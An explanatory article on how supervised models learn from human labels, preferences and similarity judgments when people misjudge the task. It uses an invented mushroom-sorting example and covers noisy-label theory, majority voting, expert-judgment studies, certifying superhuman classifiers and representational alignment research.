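# Training models on human labels and similarity judgments when people are poor guides to the task

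## The assumption that people can solve the task

Supervised learning is a standard way to train a machine-learning model. Someone collects examples, attaches an answer, called a label, to each one, and runs a program that adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels. For most tasks people supply the labels, for example by looking at a photograph and typing "dog". This works because people are very good at recognizing dogs. They are much worse at predicting how a protein folds or whether a molecule will make a useful drug, and a model trained on their answers to such questions will mostly learn what people believe. The ground truth is the correct answer, and it has to come from something other than the judgment being tested, such as an experiment or a later event. When people don't know the ground truth, whether their guidance can still bring a model closer to it depends on the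 kind of guidance they give and the kind of errors they make.

### How a model learns from people

A model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for each possible class. The training program compares those probabilities with the photograph's label, adjusts each number in the direction that would have raised the probability of the right class, and moves on to the next photograph. A label can be hard, naming a single class, or soft, spreading the probability over several. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an animal that is most likely a dog but could be a wolf or a coyote.

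As it learns, the model forms a representation of each photograph, an internal description that is usually a list of numbers, in which similar examples lie close together. Labels also shape these representations. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that calling a picture "dog" roughly amounts to claiming that it belongs closer to the centre of the dogs than to the centre of the cats. By their count, n hard labels spread evenly over k classes impose n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k) such claims, so ten pictures in two equal classes give sixty. The people who provide the labels therefore largely determine what the model treats as similar.

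With demonstrations, a person performs the task and the model learns to imitate them. The AI company OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It then trained GPT-3, which had previously learned only to continue text, on answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model began doing what prompts asked.

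People can recognise some things that they can't do. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated one-legged robot, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) taught a robot to perform one from preferences alone. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to act in ways that raised the predicted score. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, and if the first clip leads by 2, the probability is about 88%. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's contractors later ranked GPT-3's answers in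 much the same way, after writing answers of their own.

The fourth kind of guidance is the similarity judgment, a person's report of how alike two things are or which of three is the odd one out. Each answer breaks down into triplets, comparisons of the form "is A closer to B than to C?". *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) fitted a teacher model to human odd-one-out choices, used it to judge a much larger set of photographs, and retrained other vision models to agree with it. Before retraining, one of those models represented lizards as similar to plants and fruits, which share their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it grouped lizards with other animals. Retraining improved results in 32 of 40 tests in which a model had to learn each class from a single labelled example, so human similarity data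 can be useful.

### The assumption and its exceptions

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task, whereas someone judging clips only has to recognize a good backflip. But all of these methods require people to understand something about the task, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) are unusually open about this assumption in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They measured representational alignment, the degree to which a model and people agree on which things are similar, and found that highly aligned vision models learn new categories well from a few examples (the relationship is U-shaped, as poorly aligned models also do better than moderately aligned ones). They say in their discussion that they assumed throughout the study that the task was "designed and specified by humans, or at least easily solvable by humans".

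They then name three fields where this assumption fails: protein folding, drug design and social network analysis. They say models in these fields need a different inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. They recommend geometric biases, such as designing a network so that rotating a molecule leaves its predicted energy unchanged. The model should match the laws that govern the system rather than how people see it. This is a caveat rather than a finding, because every experiment in the paper used pictures of things that people can recognise.

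In their introduction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a twenty-first-century chemist. Both know the materials of the world intimately, but when the chemist demonstrates a reaction, the alchemist learns little from it because the way he classifies substances does not fit how they behave. Sucholutsky and Griffiths use the example to argue that a learner does better when it shares its teacher's representation. If the alchemist were the teacher, however, a student who absorbed his sense of which substances are alike would agree with him closely and be worse placed to learn chemistry. Their argument allows for this, since they claim a benefit from alignment only "to the extent that humans have accurate representations of the world".

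### Five ways for human data to fail

An invented example helps distinguish the failures. A foraging club wants a model that separates poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Its members sort mushrooms by cap colour, believing that red caps are poisonous and brown caps are safe. The poison is actually a colourless, odourless compound found in some mushrooms of both colours. The club photographs every mushroom and scans it in infrared. The compound shows up in the scans, but nobody in the club can read them.

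**Random errors** are slips, as when a member means to press "edible" and hits "poisonous". They don't depend on the mushroom, so they fall in both directions and cancel out over many labels, and one can calculate how many extra labels this takes. Standard methods allow for them. In the backflip study, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so their reward model never predicts more than 95% agreement, however much better one clip is. Sucholutsky and colleagues treat noise as a fixed probability that the answer to a triplet is flipped. Because both probabilities are fixed, neither method accounts for mistakes that depend on what the person is shown.

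**Systematic error.** Every member of the crowd calls the poisonous brown mushrooms edible. Because they all make the same mistake, their errors don't cancel, and adding a thousand members who share it wouldn't help. The model learns the colour rule with growing confidence. The error also distorts the model's representation, since sorting ten mushrooms into five red and five brown implies sixty claims about distance, all based on colour.

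**Distinctions that people cannot perceive.** The members fail because they cannot see the compound, however careful or well paid they are. The scan contains the information needed to detect it, but their labels do not. If they guess, their errors are random, and if they fall back on cap colour, their errors are systematic. This failure therefore overlaps with both kinds of error, but it is listed separately because the usual remedies, clearer instructions and better-trained labellers, do not help.

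The appendix to the backflip study contains a small example of this. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Someone watching a video cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That was sensible in a study of preference learning, but it amounts to changing the task to fit what the judge can see, which the foragers cannot do.

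**Similarity judged on irrelevant features.** Suppose the club shows members three mushrooms and asks for the odd one out, without mentioning poison. They choose by colour, which isn't a mistake because the question has no right answer. But a model trained on their choices learns to group mushrooms by colour and ignore the scan. When a laboratory later supplies a few true labels, the model will extend each one to mushrooms of a similar colour, even when they differ in whether they are poisonous.

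Much of the available similarity data comes from people who had to decide for themselves what "similar" meant. *From photos to sketches*, which compares how people and neural networks process pictures of objects, deliberately gave participants no instructions on how to find the odd one out, so that they could use any information that seemed relevant to them. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) instead split 695 students into groups and told each group which aspect of the objects to compare. Given a parrot, a chick and a tractor, a student comparing concepts should pair the two birds, while a student comparing where things are found should pair the chick with the tractor, because both belong on a farm. Both answers are correct, so it is worth asking "similar for what purpose?" before using human similarity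 judgments to train a model.

Even when every label is correct, the choice of examples can be skewed. Imagine a mushroom club that has a laboratory correctly label every mushroom it picks, but whose members are afraid of red caps and pick only brown ones. A model trained on these mushrooms gets accurate labels for brown ones and no information about red ones.

Exact labels can produce a bad model in this way. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, while the agent was still playing badly. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The program's answers were correct, but they covered only the situations that a beginner gets into. A related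 problem arises when two features always occur together in a sample. In their survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note that shape and texture go together so closely in natural photographs that a model which relies on one can look as if it agrees with people who rely on the other.

### When human opinion is the target

So far, we have assumed that the mushroom is poisonous or harmless regardless of what the club thinks. But if the question is whether the mushroom soup tastes good, or whether it is rude to serve it without mentioning what is in it, no independent fact could make the members' answers wrong. If the whole club dislikes the soup, it is a bad soup for that club, so the idea of a shared systematic error mostly doesn't apply. This is the first half of the assumption that Sucholutsky and Griffiths state, that people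 have the answer because they designed the task.

People still make random errors, and the problem of unrepresentative examples becomes one of unrepresentative people. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader "human values". This problem is about whose opinion counts, so adding a better-informed judge does not solve it.

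*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) compares a target based on human opinion with one that is not. Learning agents first had to predict scores averaged from the ratings of 20 people. On a range of ratings that reflect human values, agents with a more human-like sense of similarity learned faster and generalised better, though the gain in generalisation was not statistically significant for ratings of how difficult a task was. As a control, the researchers then made the reward depend on the length of the text. A similarity measure based on length worked better than human similarity on this task, but was no use for learning the values. The human notion of similarity was no worse than before, but the target no longer depended on human opinion.

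Many real tasks mix matters of taste and matters of fact. When a contractor ranks two chatbot answers, a single ranking has to cover both tone and accuracy. This can still work well when the contractor can check the facts. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of their trained model's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

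### Where else the truth can come from

For a question with an independent truth, the obvious remedy is to stop asking people. The club could run an experiment by sending its mushrooms for chemical analysis. It could also record who fell ill after dinner, which would give it outcome labels, based on what happened rather than on an expert's opinion. In a game such as Go, the rules determine the winner. For some tasks, a computer can run a formal check, for instance whether a final answer matches or whether a program passes its tests. A training score that a rule computes this way, without a human judge, is a checkable reward.

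*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls a signal of this last kind "algorithmic" and treats producing it as trivial, but says that most useful tasks lack one. Some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither perform these tasks nor follow them closely enough to judge the results. Outcomes would eventually show whether some of them were done well, but a training run cannot wait several years for economic growth figures. Experiments are also limited because somebody chooses which ones to run, so the choice of examples can be biased even when every label is correct.

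The last candidate is the model itself. A large model may already have learned more about a task than its human supervisors know. Their labels then need only prompt it to use what it has learned, which they can do even when many of them are wrong. Researchers call this elicitation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests the idea by analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model as the student. Unlike an experiment or a lost game, elicitation does not show whether the answer is right. The researchers needed ground-truth labels to measure how well it had worked, and they acknowledge that there will be none for tasks humans cannot evaluate. They also warn that their set-up may have made elicitation artificially easy, because the strong models' training text already contained examples of such tasks done at a human level.

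## What a learner can recover from wrong labels

A model trained on wrong labels can end up more accurate than any of the people who labelled its data, or it can make their mistakes more consistently than they do. Whether the mistakes depend on the example affects the outcome much more than the error rate does.

### Two sets of labels, both 80% right

Suppose the mushroom club labels 1,000 mushrooms and gets 800 right. In the first case, the members can recognise poisonous mushrooms but are careless, so every label has the same 20% chance of being wrong. About four in five labels are then right in any group of similar mushrooms. The model can learn the right answer without knowing which labels are wrong, because the right label is the most common one in the group. With enough mushrooms and a model flexible enough to represent the true rule, accuracy can approach 100%.

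Now suppose that the members go by cap colour instead. Colour gives the right answer for 800 of the mushrooms, and the members label 95% of these correctly. The other 200 are poisonous brown mushrooms and harmless red ones, and the members label only 20% of these correctly. That makes 760 + 40 = 800 correct labels, the same 80% as before. The model that best fits these labels corrects the members' 40 errors on the first group, but it gets all 200 of the others wrong, including the 40 that the members labelled correctly. Its accuracy is therefore also 80%.

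Testing the model on fresh labels from the club wouldn't reveal the problem. The colour rule would agree with 92% of them (95% of the ordinary mushrooms and 80% of the misleading ones), while a perfect poison detector would agree with only 80%. Anyone using the club's labels to choose between the two would pick the colour rule. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that, in general, the gap between a model's error on noisy labels and its true error depends on the covariance between the noise rate and the model's correctness, which reflects whether the model tends to be right where the labels are unreliable. If the noise is uniform, the covariance is zero. The colour rule is right only where the labels are good, which inflates its score.

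Much of the theory of noisy labels is about "noise-tolerant" training methods. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) defines a method as noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives a classifier as accurate as one trained on clean labels. This is easier to achieve when the noise is uniform. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) also covers noise that varies from example to example, but its results for such noise require the best classifier to have zero loss on clean data. No result of this kind helps with the 200 misleading mushrooms, because most of their labels are wrong and the classifier that fits them best is also wrong.

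### Asking more people

The obvious remedy for unreliable labellers is to ask several and take the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps, in a result now known as the jury theorem. Suppose each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the accuracy of the majority climbs towards 100% as voters join, and if p is below one half, it sinks towards zero. For five voters who are each right 60% of the time, one adds up the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right:

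10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

If five people vote independently between two labels and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such voters, it would be right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the accuracy of a majority of five falls to 32%.

The club's members are right 80% of the time, which by the theorem gives a majority of five an accuracy of about 94%. The careless club would reach that figure, but the colour-sorting club gets only about 81%, because its majority is almost always right on the ordinary mushrooms and right on only 6% of the misleading ones. A larger crowd would do slightly worse, with its accuracy falling towards 80% as lucky majorities on the misleading mushrooms become rarer.

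The members never confer, but their errors are still correlated because the same cues mislead them. If one member has mislabelled a mushroom, it is probably a misleading one, and the chance that the next member also gets it wrong rises from 20% to 65%.

An online quiz in *The New York Times* asked readers to guess from a Google Street View image whether a neighbourhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 16 million of these guesses, roughly 1,600 per image. Individual guesses were right 62.7% of the time on the test images. If the guesses had been independent, a majority of 1,600 would practically never have been wrong, but the actual majority was right for 70.7% of the images.

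To find out why, the researchers trained a model on 52,025 other street images with known election results and combined its predictions with the crowd's. This reached 75.2% accuracy, which they take as an estimate of the best anyone could do from the pictures. By that estimate, most of the crowd's remaining errors come from pictures that don't show enough to tell how the neighbourhood voted. A photograph might show the only Trump-supporting house in a Biden neighbourhood, and everyone who sees it would reasonably make the same mistake. Only the 4.5 points between the crowd's accuracy and this estimate count as bias, where people gave features of the picture the wrong weight. This is a lower bound, since a better model would widen the gap. Of the 21 test images where the crowd leaned most wrongly towards Trump, 15 (71%) showed a pickup truck, compared with 41% of a sample of all the test images.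 Still, the majority vote was eight points more accurate than a single guess, which is a good improvement for a method that needs no ground truth.

A plain majority counts a careful labeller and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published what became the standard way to weight them:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate how often each labeller departs from it, separately for each class.
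3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the labellers who now look reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

If two classes are equally common and a labeller is right with the same probability p on both, their vote gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)). A labeller who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, who have 0.41 each. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite answer.

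But we can't tell from the votes alone who is usually wrong. Five labellers who are each right 80% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as five who are each right 20% of the time, if all the true answers are swapped. The method therefore has to assume that the labellers are, on average, better than chance. Later methods need similar assumptions. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) shows how to learn without knowing the noise rates, but it assumes that the error rates for the two classes add up to less than 1 and that errors don't depend on the features of the example.

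Weighting can even make the colour-sorting club's results worse. Suppose a sixth member learns to read the infrared scans and labels every mushroom correctly. She agrees with the majority of the other five on 81% of the mushrooms, while each of them agrees with that majority on about 92%. She therefore looks like the least reliable labeller, and her vote gets the smallest weight.

### What a noisy label is worth

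Information theory puts a price on random errors. A correct answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question conveys one bit. If a random error flips the answer with probability e, the label conveys at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

A binary label that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information about the true label, so it takes at least 3.6 such labels to convey as much as one clean label. At 60% accuracy, each label carries about 0.029 bits, and it takes roughly 34 to match a clean one. At 55%, it takes about 138. Poor labels are still usable if they are cheap enough to collect in bulk and the flips really are random.

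The formula gives the same value for e = 0.8 as for e = 0.2, so a label that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is wrong 20% of the time. The club's labels for misleading mushrooms would be useful to someone who knew which mushrooms those were and could reverse the labels, but nobody knows which ones they are without ground truth.

If someone does know the error rates, training can correct for them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, do this by changing the loss, the penalty that a model's prediction incurs and that training tries to reduce. Call the two classes +1 and −1, and let ρ(y) be the chance that an example of true class y gets the opposite label. If ℓ(t, y) is the ordinary loss for prediction t and label y, the corrected loss is

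[(1 − ρ(−y)) ℓ(t, y) − ρ(y) ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1)).

The careless club has a 20% error rate for both classes. If the ordinary loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the corrected loss is −1/3 when the prediction matches the label and 4/3 when it doesn't. A correct prediction matches the label 80% of the time, so its average loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × (4/3) = 0. The average loss for a wrong prediction is 1. On average, the model therefore incurs the same loss as it would with clean labels.

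The divisor shrinks as the error rates rise, which makes the corrected penalties more extreme. At 40% errors in both classes, the two penalties become −2 and 3, and the learner needs many more examples for such large swings to average out. Even so, the methods that Natarajan and colleagues propose reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. The researchers didn't need to know the exact error rates in their experiments, because they tuned them on held-out data. However, the methods assume that the chance of a label being flipped depends only on the true class.

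The colour-sorting club does not meet that condition. Its average error rate is still 20%, but using that rate in the formula gives the wrong answer for a misleading mushroom an average loss of 0 and the right answer an average loss of 1, because the correction treats the minority of correct labels as noise.

The formula also shows why more labels can't restore a distinction that people don't perceive. Suppose the members call 95% of brown mushrooms edible, whether or not they contain the poison. The error rate is then 95% for poisonous brown mushrooms and 5% for harmless ones. These add up to 1, so the divisor is zero and the corrected loss is undefined. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help a model tell the two kinds apart. The labels in the earlier example do carry some information, since members label 5% of harmless brown mushrooms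 "poisonous" but 20% of poisonous ones. With many labels for each mushroom, a model could learn that the club disagrees more about some than about others. It would still need outside evidence to learn that the majority is wrong about those mushrooms and not merely less sure.

### How a model can beat its teachers

A model can easily be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data when enough of their errors are random. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied a set of small photographs that crowdworkers had sorted into ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Three sets of human labels were between 81.9% and 82.8% correct. Thirteen models trained on labels of this kind scored between 84.5% and 90.0% on other photographs from the set. Ordinary training, with no special treatment of label noise, reached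 85.0%. People were still more accurate than the models on the photographs where the models were least confident.

Psychologists found the same effect long before neural networks worked well. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a review of studies that compared clinical prediction, made by an expert's judgment, with statistical prediction, made by a formula using the same sort of information. The formulas generally did at least as well. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found no study from the following 25 years in which clinical judgment was better when both methods used the same recorded information.

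His explanation is that people are much better at noticing what is relevant than at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a number of features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed the relevant signs but lost the information when they combined them into one rating.

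Researchers fitted those formulas to actual outcomes, which the mushroom club doesn't have. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could improve on an expert without being fitted to outcomes. He took 11 personality questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients, and the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from those scores whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to that psychologist's ratings. He then compared both the ratings and the formula's results with the patients' actual diagnoses.

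The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the typical formula reached 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the formulas beating the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists 72% of the time. He attributes this to reliability. A clinician may judge the same case differently from one day to the next, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores.

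A person's label can depend heavily on when they are asked for it. In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava asked 58 people to choose between safe and risky gambles, then repeated the questions one or two weeks later. The typical person's agreement with their own earlier choices was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These questions have no right answer, so the score measures consistency rather than error.

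Goldberg also breaks down a judge's accuracy into parts, which makes it possible to see what this kind of model can't fix. The judge's correlation with the truth is

G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and here it was 0.46. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings, and it was 0.77 for the typical psychologist. G measures how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one, and it was 0.68. C covers whatever the judge gets right that no weighted sum can capture, and it was only 0.08. Replacing the judge with the formula removes the inconsistency, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second term drops out, leaving G·Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. G stays the same, so if the psychologist puts too much weight on a score that barely helps predict the diagnosis, the formula will do so in every case.

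Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one, and gave a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the average did no better (0.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error. Both were well below the 0.46 that a formula fitted to the diagnoses could reach. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that misconceptions shared by the judges will carry over into the model.

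Dawes tested whether these formulas distil what the experts know by comparing them with formulas whose weights were random apart from their signs. He had made the case for such formulas in a 1972 paper, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. The table gives each method's average correlation with the truth. In the last task, people estimated values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses.

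| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well, and simply adding up the standardised scores did better still. So what mattered in the experts' knowledge was which scores to look at and whether a high value was a good or a bad sign. Their sense of how much each score should count added little or nothing. For anyone collecting human guidance this is quite encouraging, because people may be able to supply the useful part even when their final answers are poor.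 But if they never thought to record a relevant feature, or have its direction backwards, no consistent use of their judgments will put that right. (Elicitation, which draws on what a model already knows, is a different mechanism.)

Dawes knew of one published case in which people predicted better than the models of their judgments. Loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt were right about 74% of the time, while the models were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios and found that 72% of the models then beat their loan officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right for 80% of the firms.

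### Certifying a model without the right answers

Human labels are a poor measure of a model that can be better than the people who provided them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) nevertheless shows how, under certain assumptions, to establish from human labels alone that a model is more accurate than the average annotator.

The rate at which annotators agree limits how accurate they can be. If two annotators are each right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least p² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so p can't exceed the square root of their rate of agreement. For example, annotators who agree 81% of the time are at most 90% accurate. For a larger group, the limit is the square root of the average agreement between pairs.

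Xu and colleagues use the model's agreement with the annotators' combined answer, such as a majority vote, as a floor for the model's accuracy. Agreement can be lower than true accuracy because it counts against the model every item that the model gets right and the majority gets wrong. But it also counts in the model's favor the items where both give the same wrong answer. The floor holds if, on the items that the majority gets wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to give any particular wrong answer. If the floor is above the ceiling for the average annotator's accuracy, the model is better than the average annotator, and a further calculation gives the confidence that this result isn't due to chance in the sample.

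They applied this to published results on two language tasks. The first is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best model they list agreed with the majority on 91.9% of test items, while the ceiling for the annotators was 90.4%, or 87.9% by a tighter estimate. Using the tighter estimate, they were 99.99% confident that the model was superhuman. The second task is sorting film-review sentences into positive and negative. The best model also exceeded the ceiling there, but they were only 62% confident that it was superhuman. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, no model they list came close to the ceiling.

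Unlike the jury theorem, the method doesn't require annotators to err independently. The ceiling allows their correct answers to be positively correlated, and it holds in both versions of the mushroom club, but the floor fails in one. With five careless members who make only random errors, the ceiling is 82%, and a perfect model would agree with their majority 94% of the time, so the method correctly certifies it as superhuman. With five members who sort by colour, the ceiling is 93%. The model that has learned the colour rule agrees with their majority 98.7% of the time, so the method certifies it as superhuman too, although the model and the members are all 80% right. The floor fails here because the model makes the same mistake as the majority on nearly every mushroom that the majority gets wrong. Given 10,000 mushrooms, the method's confidence would still be nearly 100%, because it accounts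 only for sampling error.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks where they knew the answers. Ten annotators looked at 100 generated images and named the most common colour or shape in each. They were right 84% of the time on colours but only 54% on shapes. The assumptions held on both tasks. But the models were trained on separate computer-generated images, not on the annotators' answers, so they could not have picked up the annotators' mistakes. A model that has learned from the same people, or from others who share their beliefs, is much more likely to break the condition.

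The paper recommends collecting a small set of true labels wherever possible to check the assumptions. For example, if the club sent 50 randomly chosen mushrooms to a laboratory, a model that was truly 98.7% accurate would get about one wrong, and the colour rule would get about ten wrong.

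## Human similarity judgments and image models

People can judge honestly and carefully which problems are alike and still miss what it takes to solve them. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), the psychologists Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked people to sort textbook physics problems into groups with similar solutions. Novices mostly grouped the problems by the objects in them, such as ramps, springs or pulleys, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law.

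In three made-up problems, the task is to find how fast a block is moving at the bottom of a smooth ramp, how hard someone must push to hold the block still on the ramp, and how high a spring throws a ball. A novice would probably pair the two ramp problems, while an expert would pair the sliding block with the ball because conservation of energy solves both.

A model that learned its representation from the novices' groups would make the same kind of mistake as one that groups mushrooms by cap colour. If a physicist labelled one ramp problem "use conservation of energy", the model would tend to apply that label to all other ramp problems. The quality of similarity data therefore depends on whether the people who supply them can recognise what determines the answer.

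Most research on similarity judgments uses photographs of everyday objects, where almost everyone is an expert. This is the best case for human guidance.

### Alignment as a noisy channel

Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue mathematically that a learner should benefit from representing the world as its teacher does. They first convert each representation into a list of answers to triplets. For n objects there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 distinct triplets, so ten objects give 360. The misalignment between a person and a model, ε, is the share of triplets on which their answers differ.

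Suppose Alice wants to teach Bob about an animal that only she can see. She can only tell him which of two familiar objects it is closer to, such as a wolf rather than a cat. Bob finds the wolf and the cat in his own representation and rules out the half of the space nearer to the cat. If he and Alice represent the n familiar objects identically, he needs at least on the order of d log n answers to place the new animal among them, where d is the number of dimensions.

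If their representations differ, some of Alice's answers will send Bob to the wrong half. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat each answer as a bit that flips with probability ε on its way to him. By the same formula that gives the value of a noisy label, an answer then carries at most 1 − H(ε) bits, and the minimum rises to the order of

d log n / (1 − H(ε)).

At 90% agreement, this minimum is 1.9 times as high as at perfect agreement, and at 50% no number of answers is enough. Below 50% the minimum falls again, because Bob can reverse the answers if he knows that most are flipped. In theory, 10% agreement is therefore as good as 90%. Since class labels can also be turned into triplets, Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict a U-shape, in which models that agree with people very often or very rarely learn new classes from a few labels and those in between struggle.

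This argument concerns agreement with whoever provides the answers. That is a person for photographs of dogs, but it should be an expert for the physics problems and a laboratory for the mushrooms. If the novices' similarity judgments match the experts' on 60% of triplets, a model that copies the novices perfectly also agrees with the experts on 60%. By the formula, its minimum is then about 34 times that of a model that copies the experts. The theory therefore provides no reason to imitate people who misunderstand the task.

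### The test on 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people, using three measures of alignment. Pearson correlation uses the similarity ratings themselves, Spearman correlation uses only their order, and triplet alignment is the share of triplets on which the model and people agree.

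They then left each model's representation unchanged and fitted simple classifiers to it, using 1 to 80 labelled examples for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. On all three measures, the five most aligned models learned best. The five least aligned models generally did better than the five closest to the average.

The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify. When models were ranked by Pearson correlation, the five most aligned classified 59.9% of the photographs correctly, the five in the middle 10.3% and the five least aligned 30.9%. Ranking by triplet agreement gave smaller differences, with accuracies of 44.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%.

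Some of this relationship reflects the models' general ability. Across the 491 models, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs has a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on ImageNet-A and a weak U-shaped relationship with alignment. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjust for ordinary ImageNet accuracy in a separate analysis, the remaining correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-A and the squared distance from average alignment is 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variance. For learning CIFAR-100 classes from one example each, they put the figure at about 20%, a large share given how much else differs between the models.

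The alignment scores came from photographs of natural objects and were less predictive for pictures that looked different. The relationship was weaker for clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, although people read digits well. A model's agreement with people about animals and furniture is therefore poor evidence of how well it will perform on microscope slides.

### Problems with the U-shape

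The proof shows only that one student's lower bound is smaller than another's, which doesn't establish its conclusion that the first student needs fewer answers. If one student needs at least 100 answers and another needs at least 200, the first might still need 500 and the second 250.

The theory also treats disagreements as random flips, but most probably have a cause. A model that relies on texture may confuse lizards with leaves every time and never have trouble with buses. It might disagree with people 20% of the time overall, yet learn a new kind of bus easily and keep misplacing new lizards. Regular disagreements can also be less harmful than random ones, because a student can learn the pattern and correct for it. As with wrong labels, the rate alone doesn't show how much a student can learn.

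Another problem is that the theory predicts the worst performance at 50% agreement with people on triplets, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths's data analysis uses each model's squared distance from the sample's average alignment. This tests whether unusual models do better than typical ones, which is the same as testing the theory only if the average is 50%. If every model agrees with people more than half the time, the theory predicts that performance rises with alignment, and something else must explain why the least aligned models do well.

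Their supplement lists all 491 models but not their triplet agreement, so it doesn't show whether any falls below 50%. It describes weaker models as having alignment "near 0.5" but doesn't specify the measure. A value of 0.5 is chance level for triplet agreement but substantial agreement for a Pearson correlation.

Later results for other models suggest that agreement below 50% is unusual. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested standard vision models on odd-one-out questions about very different objects, the lowest score was 36.1%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, which corresponds to 50% agreement on triplets.

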